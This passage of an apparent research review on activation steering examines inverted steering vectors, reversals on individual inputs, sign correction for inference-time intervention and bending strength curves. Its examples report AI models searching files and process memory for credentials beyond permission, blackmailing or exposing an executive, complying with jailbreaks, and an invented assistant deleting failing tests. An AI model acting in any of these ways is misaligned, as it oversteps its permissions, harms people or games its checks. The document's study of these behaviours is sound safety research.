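The more the $d_i$ cancel, the shorter $v$ is relative to them. If the $d_i$ all have about the same length, their average cosine with $v$ is about the length of $v$ divided by that length. Braun found that the individual differences were around twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. These ratios imply average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, or typical angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75. In the least steerable datasets, the typical angle is so close to 90 degrees that a modest spread would reverse the effect on many questions.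 The intended effect is also weak at such angles, so a slight push towards "Yes" could determine the sign of the measured effect.

The assumption about $d_i$ does not explain why, for some prompt types, the mean effect on the six least steerable datasets was negative. In the prompt experiments, adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. This may be because an instruction adds the same component to every difference, which would raise the cosines without making the questions respond to steering in the same way. A developer can therefore treat low agreement as a warning, but high agreement isn't enough to show that a vector is safe to use.

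The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering direction. As for probes, the measure is the gap between the classes' mean scores relative to the spread within a class. The scores formed two tight, separate groups in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

The separation that matters for steering is along the vector that will be added, preferably measured on held-out examples. The accuracy of the best available probe should not replace this measure. Braun fitted other linear classifiers that separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even in a dataset that was hard to steer, but tested them on the same 1,000 activations used for fitting. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with more entries than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, including a random one.

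All of these results come from two-choice questions, and the results on the predictors come from a single model. These questions make the sign easy to measure, but they also create the letter and word effects that account for some of the reversals. Steering might be more reliable on free-form text.

### Steering both ends of 1,035 pairs

Recent work on free-form text is more encouraging. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Matched stories share a setting and characters but express opposite ends of the pair. The difference between the mean activations for the two ends gives a direction for each pair, and directions computed from separate halves of the stories had a median cosine above 0.99. The average difference is therefore precise, but the differences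 between individual matched stories may still disagree.

They then steered towards both ends of 1,035 pairs in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with 24 neutral prompts per pair. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended end, on relevance and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any rating is zero. At the best combination of layer and strength, the mean score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

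Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that their vectors steer almost every pair, but they support this with mean scores and selected examples, not with a count of the pairs or prompts on which the intended sign held. Readers can't work out that count from the means alone. Qwen's mean of 1.24 could come from 62% of replies scoring a perfect 2 and 38% scoring 0, or from about 83% scoring 1.5 (weak expression in a relevant, fluent reply) and 17% scoring 0.

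The scoring could also miss reversals, because the judge rated only the end of the pair that the researchers were steering towards. A neutral reply with no deception and an unusually honest steered reply both score 0 for deception, so a shift in the wrong direction looks the same as no shift. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared each reply with its unsteered version, but this doesn't help when both scores are zero. Rating both ends of the pair in every reply, before and after steering, would reveal these cases.

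A high score for the intended trait can also hide an unwanted change. In one example, the researchers steered Llama towards terseness when a user asked for help understanding a new office policy. The model replied "I can't help with that", which is terse but also refuses a harmless request.

Adding and subtracting a vector also had asymmetric effects. At the highest strength, 47.0% of Qwen's replies were highly repetitive when the researchers subtracted a vector, compared with 16.6% when they added one. The gap was smaller in the other two models but in the same direction. A test that only adds the vector would therefore give a poor estimate of what subtracting it does.

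Scherbakov and colleagues' jailbreak experiment is better evidence about sign, because the outcome could move either way and they also tested random directions. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They steered along five safety-related directions on 520 jailbreak prompts and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. In Qwen, the mean score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 when they steered towards safety and rose slightly, to 0.549, when they steered away from it. Random directions lowered it to 0.377 and 0.400 at the same two strengths. The safety directions had the expected sign on average, and the general disturbance from adding a vector of that size can't explain the result. The effect was smaller in Llama and barely visible in Gemma. These are averages, so the scores for some of the 520 prompts may have moved the wrong way.

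So the studies don't contradict each other. Braun and colleagues also found positive average effects for every prompt type, and saw reversals only when they looked at individual questions. The neutral prompts in the newer work may also be easier to steer than the prompts developers are more likely to care about, where a model already leans strongly one way.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) trains directions so that adding and subtracting them have opposite effects. This addresses a failure in which both signs push behaviour the same way, as when adding and subtracting deception features both made deceptive responses honest. But the two effects can still be the reverse of those intended. On an anti-steerable input, adding a vector may reduce the behaviour and subtracting it may increase it, so directions trained this way still need to be tested on individual inputs.

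### How many inputs to test

For multiple-choice questions, one measurement per input is enough, because the logits don't vary from run to run. For behaviour that varies between runs, such as blackmail, each input needs many runs with and without steering. If the behaviour occurs in about half of the runs, the difference between ten steered and ten unsteered runs has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so an apparent reversal of 20 points could easily occur even if steering had no effect on that input. With 100 runs in each set, the standard error is about 7 points.

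Suppose that a researcher has measured $n$ inputs well and none of them reverses. If the true reversal rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testing 60 inputs without finding a reversal bounds the reversal rate at about 5%. If one of the 60 inputs reverses, the upper bound rises to just under 8%. A bound of 1% requires 300 inputs with no reversals. Scherbakov and colleagues used 24 prompts for each pair, so even if none reversed, the reversal rate could still be as high as about 12%.

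The bound assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the situations in which the vector will be used. Sixty rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 60 different questions. The bound also doesn't apply if the researcher chose the layer or the vector because it produced no reversals on these 60 inputs, so the test needs inputs that played no part in that choice.

A bound on how often a vector reverses across all inputs barely limits how often it reverses within a small group of them. If a vector reverses on every input in a group that makes up 2% of the total, a random sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of including none of that group. Researchers who suspect that a vector reverses on a particular group, such as questions whose trait answer is "No" or prompts that already push the model towards harm, need a separate sample of about 60 from that group to reach the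 same 5% bound.

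## Finding directions that detect a concept and suppress it when added

An inverted-steering vector scores high when a concept is present, yet adding it makes the model express the concept less on average. Torop and colleagues defined these vectors after finding them in three open models. Poor separation between the two classes gives some warning of anti-steerable inputs, but not of inverted-steering vectors, which are excellent detectors. A consistent reversal is easier to repair, since changing the sign of the steering strength may be enough.

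### The definition and the search

Torop and colleagues steered one attention head at a time by adding a vector to the head's output before it entered the residual stream. The vector was the difference between the head's mean outputs for texts with and without the concept. A vector counted as inverted only if it met three conditions over the range of strengths at which the model's answers remained usable.

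It must have a high AUROC, with the concept at the high end. It must also have a large effect in the wrong direction. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the average concept score of the model's answers at steering strength $\alpha$. The inverted effect is

$$\max_{\alpha \le 0} g(\alpha) \;-\; \min_{\alpha \ge 0} g(\alpha)$$

which compares the most that subtracting the vector raises the concept with the most that adding it lowers the concept. Finally, $g$ must fall fairly steadily as the strength rises. The measure for this is the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $g(\alpha)$, which is −1 if the score falls at every step.

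Each of the last two conditions excludes vectors that the other would allow. Suppose the score is 0.6 without steering and 0.3 at both −10 and +10, because any disturbance damages the answers. The formula gives an inverted effect of 0.3, but the rank correlation is 0, so the vector doesn't qualify. A vector that lowers the score by 0.001 at every step has a perfect rank correlation of −1 but almost no effect.

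The models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The five concepts were wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), refusal, truthfulness and corrigibility. In this dataset, corrigibility means agreeing to become less helpful, harmless or honest.

For each model and concept, Torop and colleagues took every head with an AUROC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) and steered it at 42 strengths between −200 and 200 on multiple-choice questions. They discarded strengths at which invalid answers became more common or more than 80% of the answers were the same option. Among the heads with a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower, they kept the three with the largest inverted effect, which gave 45 inverted vectors across the 15 combinations of model and concept. They chose 45 regular vectors by the same criteria with the signs reversed, then measured all 90 again on separate test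 questions.

One head in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97. Its inverted effect was 0.5 and its rank correlation was −1, so each increase in strength made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

Torop and colleagues also give examples from free text. When they asked Gemma whether it would try to gain wealth on an imaginary planet, it answered that it absolutely would. With a wealth-detecting vector added at strength 30, it answered that gaining wealth wouldn't fit its function. Qwen at first refused to poke fun at users who ask basic arithmetic questions, but agreed when the researchers subtracted a vector that detects corrigibility.

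### How a perfect detector can have a negative effect

A toy circuit with two components shows how this could happen. Let $c$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Component A outputs $c$, component B outputs $2c$, and the behaviour is B minus A.

| Input | Added to A | A | B | Behaviour (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
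| Concept absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Concept present | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without steering, the behaviour rises with the concept, and A detects the concept perfectly. But adding an amount $\alpha$ to A changes the behaviour to $2c - (c + \alpha) = c - \alpha$, which falls as $\alpha$ rises. A therefore meets all three conditions. B also detects the concept perfectly, but adding to B raises the behaviour. Even unlimited data on the outputs of A and B would not distinguish them, because the minus sign is in how the rest of the circuit uses A.

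This explanation is possible, but nobody has shown that it applies to the vectors Torop and colleagues found. They offer a way to diagnose inversion and don't claim to have found its cause. However, researchers had already found components like A in language models.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. The head is active when a repetition is likely, so its output should detect impending repetition well, but adding more of that output would make the repetition less likely.

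Why such heads form is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may correct naive copying by earlier layers or keep the model from being overconfident. They also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in the Pythia models. But suppressing one repeated word is much simpler than suppressing wealth-seeking.

A related mechanism could nevertheless apply to the multiple-choice experiments. Torop and colleagues fitted those vectors to activations at the answer letter, where the model has just read a wealth-seeking answer or its alternative, but steering affects an answer that the model has yet to give. If a head detects that an answer of some kind has already appeared and makes another of that kind less likely, its vector would be inverted. Fitting the vectors at the last token of the question would test this.

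### When later layers overcompensate

Inversion could also arise when a component A promotes the behaviour directly but later components overcompensate. Suppose adding $\alpha$ to A directly raises the behaviour by $\alpha$, and a later component responds by lowering it by $1.5\alpha$. The total effect is $-0.5\alpha$, so a researcher who traced only the direct path from A to the output would get the wrong sign.

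Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair and usually study it by removing a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer's contribution, another layer compensated. They also found that late layers lower the score of the model's most likely next token. Copy suppression accounts for some self-repair. When GPT-2 Small has to name the recipient of a gift, removing three heads that copy the correct name leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the resulting compensation to this reduced suppression.

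In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when the head was removed. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit even though that contribution was positive.

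That is evidence that compensation can reverse an effect on individual tokens. It does not show that compensation reverses the average effect of adding a steering vector, which would have to happen for the vector to have inverted steering.

### What determines the sign in a given context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derived a formula that isolates the sign. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. For a small step along a direction, let $\Delta z$ be the resulting change in the logits, and let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

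$$\underbrace{\sigma(\Delta z)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\text{corr}(r, \Delta z)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

where the standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Capacity is how much the step changes the output at all. Responsiveness is low when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain. Neither can be negative, so the sign of the effect is the sign of the alignment. If the behaviour in the toy circuit is the logit of a single word, a step along A has an alignment of −1.

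Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models, using difference-of-means directions in the residual stream. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could make such a direction suppress its concept when added.

Their results also suggest that a head's sign may differ between uses. For each context, they computed the direction that would best promote a concept. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from one context kept at most about 40% of the best possible alignment in another. These results concern small steps in the residual stream, so they are only indirect evidence about attention heads. Still, they are a reason to measure the sign again when using a vector from short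 questions in, say, long coding sessions.

### Reading the sign from later heads

Measuring how steering changes the model's text is slow when repeated for every head, so Torop and colleagues developed a diagnostic that needs no generated text. It relies on the observation that steering with an inverted vector tends to make later concept-detecting heads respond as if the concept were absent.

The procedure begins by adding a head's vector while the model reads a set of relevant questions, stopping before it answers. At the last token of each question, software records the score of every later head that detects the concept well (an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness). If $s_\alpha(q)$ is a later head's score on question $q$ when the steering strength is $\alpha$, the normalised response is

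$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean of } s_\alpha(q) - s_0(q)}{\text{standard deviation of } s_0(q)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the questions. Dividing by the standard deviation puts heads with large and small outputs on the same scale. Torop and colleagues then fit a straight line to $\kappa_\alpha$ across strengths, take its slope for each later head, and average the slopes. A negative average suggests that the vector is inverted.

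Suppose a later head's scores have a standard deviation of 4. If steering at +10 lowers its mean score by 2 and steering at −10 raises it by 2, the normalised responses are −0.5 and +0.5, and the slope is −0.05. If the only other later detector has a slope of +0.01, the average slope is −0.02, so the diagnostic classifies the vector as inverted.

In the toy circuit, whether this diagnostic works depends on the later heads. A later head that reads B − A detects the concept perfectly, and adding to A lowers its score, so the diagnostic gives the right sign. A later head that copies A detects the concept equally well, but adding to A raises its score. If most of the later detectors copied A, the diagnostic would misclassify the inverted vector as regular.

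The average slope separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and a threshold of zero classified 81% of the 90 correctly. For the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUROC rose to 0.99. The diagnostic was not trained on these vectors, so overfitting is not a concern. But all 90 came from a search for clear cases, and the diagnostic worked better on the clearer ones, so it would probably do worse on an ordinary head.

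Torop and colleagues also prove that a limited number of questions is enough to estimate $\kappa_\alpha$ accurately. This bounds the sampling error in later heads' responses, but it does not guarantee that those responses have the same sign as the change in behaviour.

### Correcting signs in inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, ranks attention heads by how well they detect a concept and steers the best ones together, all with the same sign. Any inverted heads in the group therefore counteract the rest.

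Torop and colleagues computed the diagnostic for each selected head and reversed the head's steering sign if the average slope was negative, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. For both the original and modified methods, they used validation questions to choose the number of heads (from 8 to 128) and the steering strength, allowing at most 5% of answers to be degraded. A judge model then scored the steered models' answers to test questions. The 30 experiments covered promoting and suppressing each of five concepts in three models.

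The sign correction improved 27 of the 30, by 0.9% to 138%. Gemma's truthfulness results, scored from 0 to 1, show what was going wrong.

| Method | Aim: more truthful | Aim: less truthful |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ITI | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ITI with corrected signs | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Ordinary ITI had no effect when it was meant to make the model more truthful. When it was meant to make the model less truthful, the score rose by 0.04, which could be noise with 412 test questions. The corrected version moved the score in the intended direction in both cases, and its advantage of about 0.1 over ordinary ITI is unlikely to be noise.

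The largest gain, 138%, was for corrigibility in Gemma. It must be a gain in promoting corrigibility, because a score can't fall by more than 100%. The judge scored corrigibility from 1 to 4, so the corrected version could score at most 4, and ordinary ITI must have scored no more than about 1.68, slightly below the unsteered model's 1.75.

The steering strengths that the validation search picked are also what we would expect if the heads in the original group were partly cancelling each other out. In six of the 30 experiments, the search gave ordinary ITI the weakest available strength, 0.25, which suggests that stronger steering didn't help. It never chose that strength for the corrected version.

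### How common inversion is

Torop and colleagues found 45 inverted vectors, with some in every combination of model and concept they tried. Their search kept only the three strongest cases in each combination, so the count doesn't show how common inversion is. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to steer with a random sample of good detectors and count the inverted ones.

The search also doesn't establish whether the inversion is related to the concept. A random vector will lower a behaviour about as often as it raises it. If good detectors had no systematic connection to behaviour, about half would have the wrong sign, and a search through enough heads would find some with large inverted effects. These cases would persist on new questions because their effects are real. Steering the same heads with random vectors of matched size would show whether the inverted effects are larger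 than a search would find by chance. In either case, a high AUROC would still be a poor guide to the sign.

The ITI results give some indirect evidence of how common inverted heads are. Suppose the diagnostic is wrong for 19% of inverted heads and 19% of regular ones. Then 19% of all heads will have the wrong sign after the correction. If only 10% were inverted to begin with, the correction nearly doubles the number of wrong signs. It helps only if more than 19% of the selected heads were inverted, or if its mistakes fall mainly on heads that have little effect. The second is quite plausible because the diagnostic is more accurate for stronger vectors. So the 27 improvements suggest that inverted heads do substantial damage in ordinary ITI, though they may still be a small minority.

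Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, also found that attention heads that are good at distinguishing safe code from vulnerable code can promote the vulnerable code. They took the 256 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that best distinguished the two, removed each in turn, and measured how the model's preference for the safe code changed. Some heads promoted safe code and others promoted vulnerable code. For each of five types of vulnerability, a head's rank as a detector had almost no correlation with its effect (at most 0.072 in absolute value). Steering the heads chosen by their removal effects reduced vulnerable code by 14.6% more on average than steering the heads chosen by detection. However, removing a whole head differs from adding one vector to its output, so these effects don't establish the sign of any particular vector.

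*COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the heads that best detect correct reasoning brought little or no improvement on mathematics problems and sometimes made results worse. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes a more basic problem with ranking heads by detection. On one instruction-following task, 650 heads classified the validation examples perfectly, so the choice of 48 to steer depended on how the software broke ties. With those 48 heads, ITI scored 0.0% on the task.

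### When changing the sign does not help

Three of the ten Qwen experiments did not improve, and Torop and colleagues leave explaining why to later work. The diagnostic may have reversed some regular heads, or some heads may have no consistent sign to correct.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. The study steered attention heads towards correct reasoning, using a sign chosen on validation data, and then tried the opposite sign on the same 512 test problems. Neither sign was consistently better, and reversing the sign can only fix a direction whose effect is consistently inverted. Heads chosen by how well they separated correct from incorrect reasoning also had no consistent advantage over randomly chosen ones.

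The positive results are also limited to attention heads and to steering by simple addition. Galeone and colleagues found something similar in the residual stream, where adding a direction that perfectly detects invented names made Gemma fabricate more. They traced part of this to the direction's effect on the output logits, which fell for refusal words such as "fictional" and rose for "The", a common first word of a fabricated answer. But their result does not include a test of whether the effect is monotonic across steering strengths, so it doesn't establish that this vector meets the full definition.

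### Choosing between the diagnostic and a test of behaviour

The main reason to use the diagnostic is to save time, and how much it saves depends on how the researcher measures behaviour. For the corrigibility questions in Gemma, computing the later heads' responses on one graphics card took 3 seconds per steering strength, while generating free-text answers took 2 minutes 50 seconds. Testing 128 heads at 20 strengths each would therefore take about two hours with the diagnostic and about five days with free-text answers, not counting the time to judge them. But scoring multiple-choice answers from the logits also took 3 seconds per strength. If multiple-choice questions capture the behaviour well enough, the diagnostic saves no time, and it makes more sense to measure the behaviour directly.

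For free text, Torop and colleagues used the two methods together. They ran the diagnostic on the 128 best detectors for a concept and kept the six with the most negative averages. They then generated text for those six at three positive and three negative strengths, which took 36 runs instead of the 768 needed for all 128. The diagnostic only had to find promising candidates, since any mistakes would show up in the generated text.

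It is also enough for setting the signs of a large group of heads, as in the corrected ITI, provided someone then tests the whole group on behaviour. A few wrong signs will weaken the group's effect but may not reverse it. With a single vector, there are no others to offset a wrong sign, and an error rate near 19% is far too high for a safety measure. A behavioural test is also needed when the average slope is close to zero, the later heads give conflicting results, or the steered head is so near the end of the model that few detectors come after it.

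In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's output weights to the activations at each layer and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. The peak accuracy across layers predicted how strongly steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. A trained probe's accuracy did not show where steering would work, because it was above 93% at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, even though steering at early layers had no effect. Billa's method can rule out layers where steering would be ineffective, but Billa tested it only on single-token answers and did not check for inversion.

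The angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction doesn't reliably predict whether steering will work either. Galeone and colleagues built the two directions independently and found that the cosine between them was close to chance both for JSON output format, which they could steer easily, and for fabrication, which they could not.

To test how one vector affects behaviour, a researcher should both add and subtract it on new questions. The researcher should also add random vectors of the same size to the same head, a comparison the original search lacked. If adding the vector reduces the behaviour, subtracting it increases the behaviour, and the random vectors have much smaller effects, that is good evidence that the vector is inverted in that setting, and the researcher can reverse its sign.

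## Sweeping steering strength in both directions

Changing the sign of a steering vector fixes a reversed effect only if the behaviour keeps moving in the same direction as the steering gets stronger. Testing at one strength can't show this, because the same feature can promote a behaviour at one strength and suppress it at another.

### When adding and subtracting both reduce a behaviour

In one example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched the file system for access tokens, then tried to read them from another program's memory. An SAE feature named "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed tools for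 reading the memory.

Anthropic then reran the transcript with this feature added or subtracted at a range of strengths. Subtracting it reduced the credential search, as its name suggests, and the model continued the task by ordinary means. But adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. This happened at strengths well below those that make the output incoherent.

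It helps to split such a curve into two parts. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the rate of the behaviour at steering strength $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{odd}(\alpha) = \frac{g(\alpha) - g(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{even}(\alpha) = \frac{g(\alpha) + g(-\alpha)}{2} - g(0)$$

The odd part changes sign when the steering strength does, so it is usually what people mean by the sign of a feature's effect. The even part is the change that adding and subtracting share. If a model searches for credentials in 60% of unsteered runs and in 20% of runs at both +0.1 and −0.1, the odd part is zero and the even part is −40 percentage points, but someone who compared only the two steered conditions would report no effect.

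Anthropic's summary of how emotion vectors affect destructive actions reports the rate of those actions with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted. This is a reasonable way to find vectors with a consistent sign, but a vector that reduced destructive actions by similar amounts in both directions would score about zero.

### The dual-role explanation

In some other settings, Anthropic found that adding such features at moderate strength increased the misaligned action, while at higher strengths the model mostly refused. Anthropic suggests that these features encode both the content of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. On this account, weak steering makes the model more likely to take the action by making it more salient, while strong steering also activates what Anthropic calls a guilt or refusal circuit, which can override the action.

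We can write this as a product. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the chance that the model refuses and $A(\alpha)$ the chance that it takes the action if it does not refuse:

$$g(\alpha) = [1 - R(\alpha)]\,A(\alpha)$$

If both $R$ and $A$ rise with the strength, $g$ can rise at first and then fall. The product could also explain why the credential case showed no initial rise. Anthropic picked that transcript because the model had searched for credentials in it. If the unsteered model also did this in most reruns, $A$ was already close to 1 and only refusals could change the rate.

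The direct evidence for the negative judgement comes from comparing directions. The ten emotion vectors Anthropic found most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions. The three closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

This is weak evidence. A cosine of 0.13 means that less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of these emotion vectors. The similarity is probably not due to chance, since two random vectors with 10,000 entries typically have a cosine of only about 0.01. But vectors for similar emotions tend to point in similar directions, so the ten matches amount to far fewer than ten independent confirmations. None of the three closest emotions is guilt. Similarity between directions also cannot show that the shared component causes the refusals. Perhaps the feature makes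 the model classify the code as unsafe, and safety training has taught it to refuse unsafe work.

A better test would remove the components along the negative emotion vectors from the feature's direction, rescale the result to the original length, and repeat the sweep. If refusals still occurred at the same strengths, the negative connotation would not be causing them. More plots would also help, since Anthropic plots the curve for the credential transcript but describes the non-monotonic ones only in words.

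### One feature, three conclusions

In an invented example, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug sometimes deletes the failing test instead. Its developers find a feature that is active during these deletions and run the assistant 100 times at each of seven steering strengths, measured as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector.

| Steering strength | Deletes the test | Refuses | Works normally | Incoherent |
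|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10 | 0 | 88 | 2 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | 2 | 68 | 0 |
| +0.05 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| +0.10 | 30 | 45 | 24 | 1 |
| +0.15 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| +0.30 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 97 |

A developer who tested only +0.05 would conclude that the feature promotes deletion. One who tested +0.10 would see no effect, and one who tested +0.15 would conclude that the feature suppresses deletion. At +0.30 the assistant deletes nothing, but only because it can no longer write working commands.

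The other columns show why the curve bends. Excluding refusals and incoherent runs, the assistant deletes the test in 31% of unsteered runs and in 50–56% of runs at the three moderate positive strengths. So the feature still pushes towards deletion when the assistant goes ahead, and the total falls because the assistant goes ahead less often. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the remaining runs may differ from those that end in refusal. Adding the feature would therefore be a poor safety measure even at +0.15, where it seems to work, because it would rely on refusals. Anything that weakened them would leave the push towards deletion in place.

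### Anger and blackmail

In Anthropic's experiments with emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect of steering also changed direction as strength increased, but for a different reason. In the scenario where the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail. At high strengths, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

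Exposing the affair is not blackmail, so a count of blackmail alone would make strong anger look safer than moderate anger, even though the model was still doing serious harm to the executive. Blackmail fell because the model switched to another kind of harm, whereas steering with the credential feature led to refusals. A score for "harmful use of the affair" might not have fallen at high anger strengths.

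### Why a curve can bend without a change of sign

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show that some bending is to be expected even when a vector does exactly what it should. They analyse a simplified model in which logits depend linearly on the activation and the steering vector is a difference of means. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Steering then changes the token's probability from $p_0(z)$ to

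$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

The rate of change of $\log p_\alpha(z)$ is $M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha)$, where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. As $\alpha$ grows, probability moves to tokens with a high $M$, which raises the average. A token's probability rises until the average exceeds its own $M$, and then it falls. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability.

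Suppose a vector for warnings is applied to a model whose next word will be "fine" (probability 0.90, $M = 0$), "careful" (0.09, $M = 2$) or "dangerous" (0.01, $M = 3$). At strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the combined probability of the two warning words is 10%, 49%, 91%, 99% and almost 100%. The probability of "careful" alone is 9%, 38%, 50%, 31% and 14%, so the vector would seem to reverse after strength 2 to someone who counted only that word. A score based on a fixed list of phrases can go wrong in the same way.

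The bump appeared for individual tokens in experiments on eleven language models. The rate at which a judge model found the concept in the text mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts, though in some cases punctuation replaced the concept.

Transformers rescale activations before producing logits, so a large enough steering vector dominates the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then no longer depends on the prompt, so any behaviour that requires understanding the prompt must disappear, whichever sign the researcher used.

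They also prove that, in the simplified model, small amounts of steering worsen predictions in proportion to $\alpha^2$, equally in both directions. Near zero, the intended effect is usually closer to being proportional to $\alpha$. If so, halving the strength halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter, so a feature's sign is best determined with weak steering. However, small effects take many more runs to measure.

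### A disclaimer feature across its whole range

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen organise their tests as a "steering grid". One axis is steering strength, and the other is what the researcher adds, which can be a single feature, several features together or a random direction. They argue that the usual check of a feature's name covers only one cell of this grid.

Their main example is a Qwen3-1.7B feature named "AI self-disclaimer". They asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and sampled twelve answers to each at five steering strengths. The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer and three measures of text quality. The loop detector flags very short answers and immediate repetition of a word or character. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total, relative to unsteered text. An intact answer has high diversity and no repeated five-word sequence.

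| Strength | Disclaimers | Flagged by loop detector | Relative lexical diversity | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers become less frequent when steering in either direction, so the curve is almost symmetric around zero at the extremes. At a strength of +500, the model replaces many of them with contemplative writing about "the nature of thought". Words typical of this voice rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words, so the change is real. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength are intact, and most of the others repeat the same phrases.

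The text is close to normal at only two of the strengths, 0 and −500. Going from 0 to −500 reduces disclaimers modestly, as we'd expect from the feature's name. The table is therefore good evidence that adding the feature strongly has an effect its name doesn't describe, but poor evidence that the feature's effect on disclaimers reverses in normal text.

The result in Gemma-2-2B-it is much cleaner and appears at negative strengths. Subtracting 200 units of a similar feature lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Lexical diversity stayed at 98% of its normal level. The answers that still had disclaimers also used "we", so the new voice only partly replaced the disclaimers.

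Subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so this is again not a reversal. Adding up to 200 units left the rate at 97.2%, where it had almost no room to rise. At +400 the rate fell to 55.6%, but diversity also fell sharply, to 0.51. The Gemma sweep does show that a name can correctly describe the effect of steering in one direction without indicating the effect of steering in the other.

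OpenAI avoided the ceiling problem in a study of a fault it calls undesirable validation. It steered a misaligned model away from the fault and an aligned model towards it, so the behaviour could decrease in the first test and increase in the second.

### Two comparison features and a wider search

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen swept two other Qwen features for comparison, counting answers that used philosophical vocabulary.

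| Feature's name | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

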